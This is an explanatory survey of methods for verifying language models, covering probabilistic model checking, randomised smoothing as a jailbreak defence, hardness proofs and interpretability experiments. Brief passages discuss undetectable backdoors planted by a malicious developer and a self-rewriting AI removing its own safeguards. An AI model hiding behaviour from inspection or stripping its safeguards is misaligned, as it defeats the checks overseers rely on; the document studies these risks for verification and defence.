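Engineers have long used programs called probabilistic model checkers to calculate how likely a random process is to reach a bad state. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, apply one to text generation by treating each partial text as a state. They follow only the most probable tokens and send the remaining probability to a single end state. The calculated probability is exact for this reduced process. Even if it is zero, the full model may still produce the output through an omitted token.

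In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) turn the remaining probability into an interval like the one above. One of their test systems is a small model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. There are only 7,840 possible part descriptions, so checking every input is feasible, and they built a tree for every one in the test set. Under greedy decoding, the best-trained version got every plan right. For each of its 1,176 test parts, they proved that it assigns at least 90% of the probability to plans whose steps are in a valid order.

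No plan in the explored part of any tree had its steps in the wrong order, but this does not prove that no such plan exists, because on average 2.6% of the probability was unexplored. In a sample of 200 parts, a much finer search still left about 1.9% unexplored, spread over many plans that were each very improbable.

Spieker and colleagues' second system was an 87-million-parameter model that writes chemical formulas. Searching its outputs took about nine minutes per prompt on a laptop. The search found no valid molecule for 110 of 200 prompts, and they write that the model never produces one for those prompts. This claim is also too strong, because the search stopped after 20 tokens and ignored improbable branches.

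Searching a small tree of possible replies can find harmful outputs that greedy decoding misses. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests, and none of the replies was harmful under greedy decoding. They then built trees of possible replies by following at most two tokens at each step for eight steps. The probability of harmful continuations in these trees ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B. These figures are lower bounds because they leave out everything outside the tree, but they depend on another language model judging harm from only eight tokens.

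### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to cover a whole region of inputs. Instead of asking a classifier for one answer, the operator adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the winning label has probability p > 1/2 on noisy copies of x, the vote gives the same label for every input within a Euclidean distance of

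r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) credits this type of guarantee to work by Cohen and colleagues from 2019.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and r is 1.16. The bound holds because shifting the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a shift of length s lowers the winning label's probability to Φ(2.326 − s/0.5), which is 91% at s = 0.5 and 50% at s = 1.16. The calculation depends on the classifier only through p, so it works for a network of any size.

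The radius limits the total change to an image. With colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph moves each number by about 5 steps out of 255. In a photograph with 150,000 numbers, each would move by less than one step.

The guarantee covers only the vote. The original classifier may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input, so the operator has to run the vote in the finished product. Because nobody knows p exactly, the operator uses the votes on noisy copies to calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower limit for it. Showing that p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence takes 688 votes if they all agree. Increasing that to 100,000 unanimous votes raises the radius only from 1.16 to about 1.9.

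*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic alternative, objects that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and can certify an input wrongly. It puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, and describes even that as unacceptable where security is critical. The amount of computation is a serious drawback, but the error rate is easier to fix. When the votes are unanimous, reducing the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of votes needed.

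Researchers are still developing randomized smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does not use a single noise level for all inputs, as earlier versions did, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) is intended to make certification faster. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take images and text, but certifies robustness only to changes in the image.

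Adding a random number to a word does not produce another word, so text needs a different kind of noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) bases each vote on a random subset of the prompt's tokens. Suppose each vote uses 10 tokens out of 100 and an attacker replaces 5 of the 100. Then 58% of the subsets contain none of the replaced tokens, and those votes cannot change. The other 42% might all change, so a verdict is certain to keep its majority only if it had at least 92% of the votes beforehand. This guarantee requires withholding part of the prompt from the model, and a model given only a tenth of the prompt may misunderstand the request.

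An earlier defence, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in the prompt instead. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change, and replaced the assumption with a success rate estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the estimate might not hold for a new kind of attack.

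### Certainty and confidence

These methods all offer a "guarantee", but the word means different things.

| Method | What it establishes | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete search of the tree | The exact probability for one prompt | Another prompt or decoder may behave differently |
| Partial search of the tree | Certain bounds for one prompt | The unexplored probability may be too large for the bounds to be useful |
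| Clopper–Pearson | A limit for the sampled prompts and settings, at a stated confidence | The sample may have been unlucky |
| Randomised smoothing | A radius within which the vote stays the same, at a stated confidence | The estimate of p may be too high, or the operator may use the classifier without the vote |

Only a complete search can show that a model cannot produce an output. The result holds only for the prompts searched, and only if the decoder discards tokens.

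Guaranteed bounds can be much less precise than bounds estimated from samples with the same amount of computation. The 4,068 runs that left an average gap of 18 points between Qwen3-4B's toxicity bounds could instead have produced 127 full-length samples. If none were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson method would give an upper bound of about 4% on the probability of a toxic output, with 99% confidence. Most people would find that more useful than a guaranteed bound several times as high. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than it sounds, because it assumes that the model's probabilities are the same on every run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a search with identical settings, between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts changed category because the server returned slightly different probabilities.

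The two kinds of guarantee can also be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger adversarial set, so they could apply Clopper–Pearson to the results. The search proved that, for each of 155 prompts, Llama-3.3-70B had a more than 10% chance of writing insecure code. With 95% confidence, the same therefore holds for at least 46% of the whole set. The interval's upper end, 57%, limits only the share of prompts for which the search can prove this. The true share could be higher, because the search left another 120 prompts undecided.

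## Proofs that checking a network is hard

Even the best verifiers run out of time on some small networks, and better programming is unlikely to fix this completely. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here "yes" means that the network can produce the forbidden output, and the proof is an input that makes it do so. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but Maier (2026) points out in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody has proved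 this since the question arose in 1971. NP-completeness is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that every complete verifier will be slow on some networks.

### A network that encodes a logic puzzle

The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, every variable is either true or false, and the task is to satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. A clause holds if at least one of its terms is true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give this example:

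(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Their simplest network has one hidden layer and takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. It has two kinds of neurons:

- Each variable has two neurons, ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½). The first is active if the variable is false and the second if it is true. Together they give ½ if x is exactly 0 or 1, and less for anything in between.
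- Each clause has one neuron that computes a penalty. For the first clause it is ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. Where the clause says "not", 1 − x takes the place of x.

The output y is the sum of the variable neurons minus the penalties. With n variables, y never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. In the example, n/2 is 2, so the input (0, 1, 1, 0), which gives y = 2, solves the puzzle. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives y = 1. If a puzzle has no solution, its network cannot output n/2. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network can output n/2 could therefore do the same for whether a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

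The original proof by Katz and colleagues had a mistake in the neurons added to keep every input close to 0 or 1, which also allowed 0.5. With every input at 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause would count as satisfied, even in a puzzle with no solution. Sälzer and Lange fixed this mistake and a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP.

They also showed that the problem is hard even for very simple networks. One hidden layer and one output are enough, and in another version of the proof the weights take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). The number of ReLU neurons matters more, because if it stays below a fixed limit, a verifier can solve a linear programme for every combination of active and inactive neurons in polynomial time. Twenty neurons, for example, have about a million combinations.

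An input that produces a given output is a short proof that the network *can* produce it, but a proof that the network cannot may have to be very long. If every true statement that a ReLU network cannot produce some output had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, so would every true statement that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, and most complexity theorists doubt that. So whatever proof system we choose, some true statements about what a network cannot output probably need very long proofs, even if the person writing the proof understands the network perfectly.

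### Transformers and prompts of any length

For transformers, the difficulty depends on how long the prompts may be and how precisely the network calculates. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard it is to decide whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always reaches the right answer eventually, and undecidable otherwise.

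| Length of text | Arithmetic | Does the transformer accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a fixed limit | Any that a computer can carry out | Decidable; NP-complete if the limit counts towards the size of the problem |
| Unlimited | A fixed number of bits | Decidable, but takes exponential time or worse in the worst case |
| Unlimited | Idealised, or with more bits for longer texts | Undecidable |

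Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved an even stronger hardness result for a simplified transformer with fixed precision, in which each position attends to just one other. For texts of any length, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on an unproved assumption, that such problems have no fast general method.

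The difficulty comes from small transformers that accept only very long texts. In one of Bergsträßer and colleagues' examples, the text must be a list whose entries are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each with a letter that is allowed to follow the previous entry's letter. The shortest acceptable text has 16 entries and 96 symbols. With 20-digit numbers, it would have about 23 million symbols, and a tester who tried only shorter texts would see every one rejected. A more elaborate construction counts up to 2^(2^N), which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10, although the transformer's size grows only as a power of N.

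No context window will ever hold a text of that length, so these examples do not apply to a model that reads at most a million tokens. If the prompt length is limited, the problem is the one in the first row of the table, which is still hard.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

Broader claims that nobody can verify AI often rest on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for *every* program whether it has the property. For the property "never prints the forbidden text", the proof goes as follows.

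1. Suppose that a checker always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then prints the forbidden text.
3. The new program prints the forbidden text if P eventually stops, and prints nothing if P runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

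The second step requires a system that can run any program for as long as it takes. A single pass through a network cannot do that, because it always ends after a fixed number of operations. If the context is finite, the number of possible inputs is finite too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, and a program could in principle run the network on each of them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same point about a network whose input has L bits and therefore 2^L possible values. Complete replies can also be checked this way if the service cuts them off after a fixed number of tokens. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out these checks, although no computer could finish running the network on that many prompts.

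The theorem does apply once the network is part of a loop with no limit on its running time or memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. A small network can store the table, so an agent that keeps calling this network and can read and write unlimited external memory can run any program, including the one in step 2. Melo and colleagues warn that calling a language model repeatedly can make its behaviour undecidable in this way, and suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop. Real computers have finite memory, so their behaviour is always decidable in principle. But even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

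### From Rice's theorem to AI safety

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a system cannot be both generally intelligent and "persistently certifiable as safe". On this view, a generally intelligent system must be able to compute anything a computer can, so Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that certifies the safety of such systems. Considering only finite hardware does not help, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 rules out a method that could confirm every statement true of all finite structures. If the system can rewrite itself, the problem recurs with every rewrite.

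This argument shows that no regulator will ever have a tool that accepts any program and always returns the right verdict. It does not rule out a certificate for one particular system. Suppose a system can run any program, but a final step replaces every output other than "yes" or "no" with "no". The system can still answer any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer. A one-line proof shows that it never outputs "maybe", even though, by Rice's theorem, no tool can decide that property for every program.

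Gumbau Mezquita's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem has a similar weakness. In any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, including some about the safety of programs. But these may not include the safety of any system we want to build. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a verifier must therefore be incomplete or inconsistent, but an incomplete verifier can still give guarantees if it is sound.

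Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, although checking it may take too long. Gumbau Mezquita still demands a method that covers all finite systems, because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. This is a serious worry if the system can rewrite itself without restriction, but developers can restrict it, for instance by accepting only changes that come with a machine-checked proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and counts it as a sacrifice of generality, so the disagreement is partly about what "AGI" means. If an AGI must by definition be free to remove its own safeguards, no general method can guarantee that a certificate will still hold after the next rewrite, but developers don't have to build such a system.

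*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from the same kind of theorem, despite its title. It accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify, and argues only that we should not expect a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use.

### Finding an explanation is hard too

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how hard it is to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour, a first step that one might hope would avoid these difficulties. The paper covers multilayer perceptrons, networks of ordinary layers that also form part of every transformer. It treats a circuit as a set of neurons and distinguishes circuits that must work for given inputs from those that must work for all inputs.

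| Task | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a limited number of neurons that carry over another input's output when their activations are copied from it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
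| Find a limited set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit that works by itself | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit that works by itself, and one neuron it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Find neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not to another | Fast | Unknown |

NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP. The hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder than any in NP. Proving that a network cannot produce an output means showing that something holds *for all* inputs. Finding a small circuit that always matches the network means finding out whether *there is* a small circuit that gives the same output as the network *for all* inputs. In the worst case, finding a small and fully faithful circuit is probably harder than proving directly that the network cannot produce the output.

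The first task, finding the smallest possible circuit, remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. For given inputs, researchers can translate the task into a logic problem called 3-SAT and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that no such efficient translation is likely to exist when the circuit must work for all inputs.

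The fifth task is easy because the circuit only has to preserve the behaviour and include one neuron whose removal would break it. A program can put the neurons in some order and remove them from the front. The behaviour is intact with none removed and gone with all removed, so repeatedly halving the range finds a point at which removing one more neuron breaks it. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, one of six components copies the right answer from the input and the other five cancel out. A circuit of five components that includes the copy passes the test because it fails without the copy, although the copy would be enough by itself.

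Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods, which go through components one at a time and remove each one whose removal hardly changes the output, mostly solve this easier task. That would help explain why circuits that match a network on the test inputs often fail to match it on others.

### What worst cases leave open

These are worst-case results about whole classes of networks. They describe how the work of checking grows as networks get larger, so it makes no sense to call a single network NP-complete. The proofs also use networks built to encode logic puzzles, and training might never produce similar networks.

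Real networks can be much easier to check than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' paper also introduced a verifier, which proved several of the properties of the ACAS Xu networks without trying every combination of active and inactive neurons. It could ignore many of the neurons during its search.

We cannot conclude that trained networks are generally easy to check. Adolfi and colleagues write that hardness "should not paralyze" research, but also that the evidence so far is against the hope that trained networks have a structure that makes ideal circuits easy to find. Hard cases can also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant some behaviour in a network that is impossible to detect efficiently. A buyer who does not trust the developer would do better to demand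 a proof with the network than to search the network for hidden behaviour.

Developers can make such proofs easier to find, for example through certified training. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems only from parts and operations already known to preserve the desired property. Their simplest design adds a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish, no rejected output can get through, no matter how complicated the model is, but the default answers make the system less useful.

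## Experiments on a network's internal mechanisms

Finding the smallest exact circuit may take too long, but researchers can still learn a lot about a network's mechanism by experiment. They can interrupt a run, change one of the numbers the network has computed, and see how the output changes. Most mechanistic explanations come from such experiments. The experiments can give good evidence of why a network produced a particular output, but they can't guarantee what it will do on inputs that nobody tried.

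### Swapping activations

The basic technique is activation patching. An activation is a value that some internal part of the network computes for a given input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the technique as three runs:

1. Run the network on the original input and save all the activations.
2. Run it on a changed input that lacks the information under study, and save those activations too.
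3. Repeat one of the two runs, but replace the activation of one part with its value from the other run.

A part of the network was necessary for the behaviour in the original run if replacing its value with the one from the changed input destroys the behaviour. The reverse replacement, which puts the part's original value into the changed run, tests whether that part is enough to restore the behaviour there.

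In the two-neuron network from the section on verifiers, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the input (1, 0) sets the first neuron h₁ to 1, the second neuron h₂ to 0, and y to 1. The input (0, 0) sets all three to 0. Copying h₁ from the second run into the first lowers y from 1 to 0, while copying h₂ changes nothing, so h₁ is responsible for the output at (1, 0).

Researchers can also replace an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, and the choice can change the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small open model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital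 questions made almost no difference, because these neurons have nearly the same values whatever the country. The later layers depend on that constant signal, but Yavuz found no sign that it contains anything about the particular question, so the effect of zeroing the neurons doesn't show that they hold the answer.

Automated searches for a whole circuit often use activation patching to decide which parts to remove. ACDC, which Makou and colleagues used, applies patching to the connections between a transformer's components.

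### Features that people can read

Single neurons in a language model are often hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. That is why researchers train stand-in networks with more readable units. One type, the sparse autoencoder, takes the model's internal state H at some layer and computes

features = φ(W_enc H + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec · features + b_dec ≈ H.

The function φ and the training keep most features at zero. The GPT-2 autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff tested most closely turns a state of 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a typical word. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

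A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts the output of the perceptron in a transformer layer from that perceptron's input, rather than reconstructing a state. This makes transcoders useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

Researchers summarise these connections in an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output for one prompt. They keep the attention pattern fixed and add error terms to make up for the difference between the stand-in and the original model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes the calculation between features linear, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. Researchers then delete the smallest contributions to make the graph readable. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they still have to test it on the original model.

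### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed this procedure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital.

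The attribution graph suggested that the model does take these two steps, alongside a shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together with features for capitals, these promoted a group of features that make the model say "Austin". To test this hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
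| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | The features for saying a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for saying a capital | The model names something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. This last test is the most convincing because the hypothesis predicts one particular wrong answer, the capital of California. There would be no reason to expect that answer if the intervention had merely damaged the model.

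Some of the other results are weaker evidence because the method fixes the activations before a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects on other features are bound to appear in those layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important test. They also labelled and grouped the features before running the interventions, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

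### The case for looking inside

Anthropic argues that it is hard to reason about a network's safety without understanding what happens inside it. The company hopes to find problems that are difficult to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Proofs about outputs would not reveal such a mismatch if the outputs were acceptable.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only if the researchers intervened at the line break. The finished poem alone does not show whether the model planned the rhyme or found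 it at the last moment. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes another study of rhyme planning, by Hanna and Ameisen, which sets two falsifiable conditions. The features must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect the choice of that word.

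An explanation can also help researchers predict results in cases nobody has tested. With the Dallas explanation, for example, they can predict what would happen if another state's features replaced those for Texas. Similarly, a developer who understood why a model refuses dangerous requests could look for requests that fail to trigger the refusal. This would make testing more efficient, even if it didn't produce a guarantee.

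Similar interventions have worked on several other models. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 24%, whereas removing 18 random neurons left it at 91%. Yavuz tested three smaller models on questions that also require two steps. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the models begin with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect. However, activations from an unrelated question also greatly weakened the correct answer, so the intervention works partly by disrupting the model.

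Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to explain. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes moving a research team towards safety-relevant tasks on current models, with measurable results. A method can be useful for such tasks without explaining the whole network. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their case studies "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts.

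### One mechanism does not exclude another

A claim that a network cannot produce some output must hold for every input in the specification, so an existence proof cannot establish it. In the two-neuron network, if a researcher tests only inputs with x₁ greater than x₂, h₂ is 0 on all of them. Swapping its value between these inputs changes nothing, and h₁ alone reproduces the network's output exactly, so the researcher leaves h₂ out of the circuit. The circuit then outputs 0 whenever x₂ is greater than x₁, but the full network outputs 1 at (0, 1) because h₂ is active there.

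The missing inputs would be easy to include in this case. But in a language model, a second mechanism might depend on a rare phrase, another language or an odd combination of instructions, and the researcher has no list of all the possibilities.

Interventions can be misleading even on the inputs that researchers test. Yavuz cites earlier work on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for a removed layer. So the network may normally use a component even if removing it has no effect.

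Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a network has lost an ability it can regain. The toy network of Hadad and colleagues from the previous section combines its six components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two components output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, one always outputs 0, and the sixth outputs the right answer, x₂. Removing the sixth leaves five that cancel out, so the network outputs 0 for every input and appears to have lost the ability to give the right answer. But if we also remove one component from each pair, the network computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which is x₂ again. Later changes could therefore bring back a harmful behaviour that a developer disabled by removing one component.

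Finding no active feature for a concept is also weak evidence that the model is not processing that concept. Ladner and Althoff point out that a stand-in with too few features may have none for some unsafe concept, even if the model represents it. A researcher who sees no active feature about pathogens could then wrongly conclude that the model is not processing information about them. The error terms in an attribution graph cause the same problem, because they are part of the model's calculation but nobody can interpret them.

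### Several explanations for one network

More than one description of a network's mechanism can match its outputs perfectly. The two-neuron network computes XOR when its inputs are only 0 or 1. The first neuron is 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second is 1 in the reverse case. We could describe the final step as "at least one neuron is 1" or as "exactly one neuron is 1". These rules differ only when both neurons are 1, which never happens with these inputs, so both rules fit every input.

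Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit a trained network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms passed the standard causal test, in a total of 159 places.

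The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. All these networks were tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different.

There is some evidence that the problem affects language models. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits and did not check them by generating text. Ladner and Althoff cite a study which found that sparse autoencoders learn different features even when trained on the same model and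 data. Another such study found that autoencoders for untrained, random models get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models, so readable labels are poor evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

Different circuits may represent the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small open models for a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They used tokens of different frequencies, and the circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences were mostly by-products of the search for circuits. The same tests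 detected real differences in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. So researchers have to test whether two circuits do the same thing. But Makou and colleagues found that a common testing method, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections rather than only those in the circuit, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

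Having several explanations of a network is not necessarily a problem for a claim about what it cannot output. If two circuits match the network on every input in the specification, a proof can use either, but if they match only on the tested inputs, they may make different predictions about the rest. Méloux and colleagues note that one can be pragmatic and accept any explanation that predicts and controls the behaviour well enough. But only a few researchers have checked such predictions over a whole set of inputs.

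### Sampled and verified circuits

Hadad and colleagues compared circuits tested on a few images with circuits that a verifier had checked over whole regions. Their simplest network recognises the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. It has 31 neurons besides its inputs and labels 95.2% of the test images correctly. For each of 100 trials they took three correctly classified images of the same digit and searched for a circuit as follows:

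1. Start with the whole network.
2. Set one neuron to zero, beginning with the last layer.
3. Compare the correct digit's logit in the reduced network with its logit in the full one.
4. If the two differ by at most 2, leave the neuron out. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Continue until every neuron has had its turn.

The sampling method made the comparison in step 3 only on the three images, while the verified method made it for every image that differs from one of them by at most 0.01 at each pixel. For the verified method, Hadad and colleagues joined the circuit and the full network into one network with shared inputs, then used α,β-CROWN to prove a limit on the difference between their outputs.

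Sampling took an average of 0.3 seconds per circuit, but only 19.2% of the resulting circuits stayed within the limit throughout the region. All of the verified circuits did, and finding each one took about 612 seconds. The other networks, which work on photographs, traffic signs and images of a runway, gave similar results:

| Network | Components | Average circuit size, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that held | Seconds per circuit, sampled / verified |
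|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 / 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 / 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 / 991 |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 |

The verified circuits have a 100% success rate because the method removes a neuron only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still matches. The low rate for sampled circuits is the more important result. For about four in five of them, some image very close to the tested ones makes the circuit and the network disagree by more than the limit. Timeouts don't explain the low rate, since Hadad and colleagues excluded the roughly 1% of MNIST trials that ran out of time.

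The percentage of circuits that pass depends heavily on the test. With half the original pixel change, 46% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed, and with five times the original, none did. In the original region, 73% passed when a circuit only had to preserve half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up.

A larger region also makes the explanation less useful. When the allowed pixel change was five times as large, the verified MNIST circuits contained almost 29 of the 31 neurons on average. They matched the network over the region but were hardly simpler than the network.

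Setting the excluded neurons to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because the full network might never produce that combination of values. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to match the full network for every set of values that the excluded neurons could take as the input varied over a region. Of the MNIST circuits found by setting neurons to zero, 58% met this requirement, as did 56% of those found using average values.

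The guarantee for the verified circuits does not establish what the network cannot output. The main test limits the difference in only the correct digit's logit, so another digit's logit could still exceed it. The guarantee also covers only small regions around three images.

### How well the stand-ins match a language model

Ladner and Althoff tested autoencoders and transcoders for five families of language models. They chose a word in each sentence and reworded the text before it in three ways, from mildest to strongest: replacing a single word with a synonym, replacing all the content words, and having a language model rephrase the sentence. They recorded the internal state each version produced at the chosen word, found the smallest box containing these states, and searched the box for a state that changed the 20 most active features as much as possible.

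They measured the overlap between the old and new top 20 by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. An overlap of 0.33 therefore means that about 10 of the 20 features stayed. The table shows the results for the worst layer of six of the nine stand-ins:

| Stand-in | One synonym | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
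| Gemma 2 2B autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

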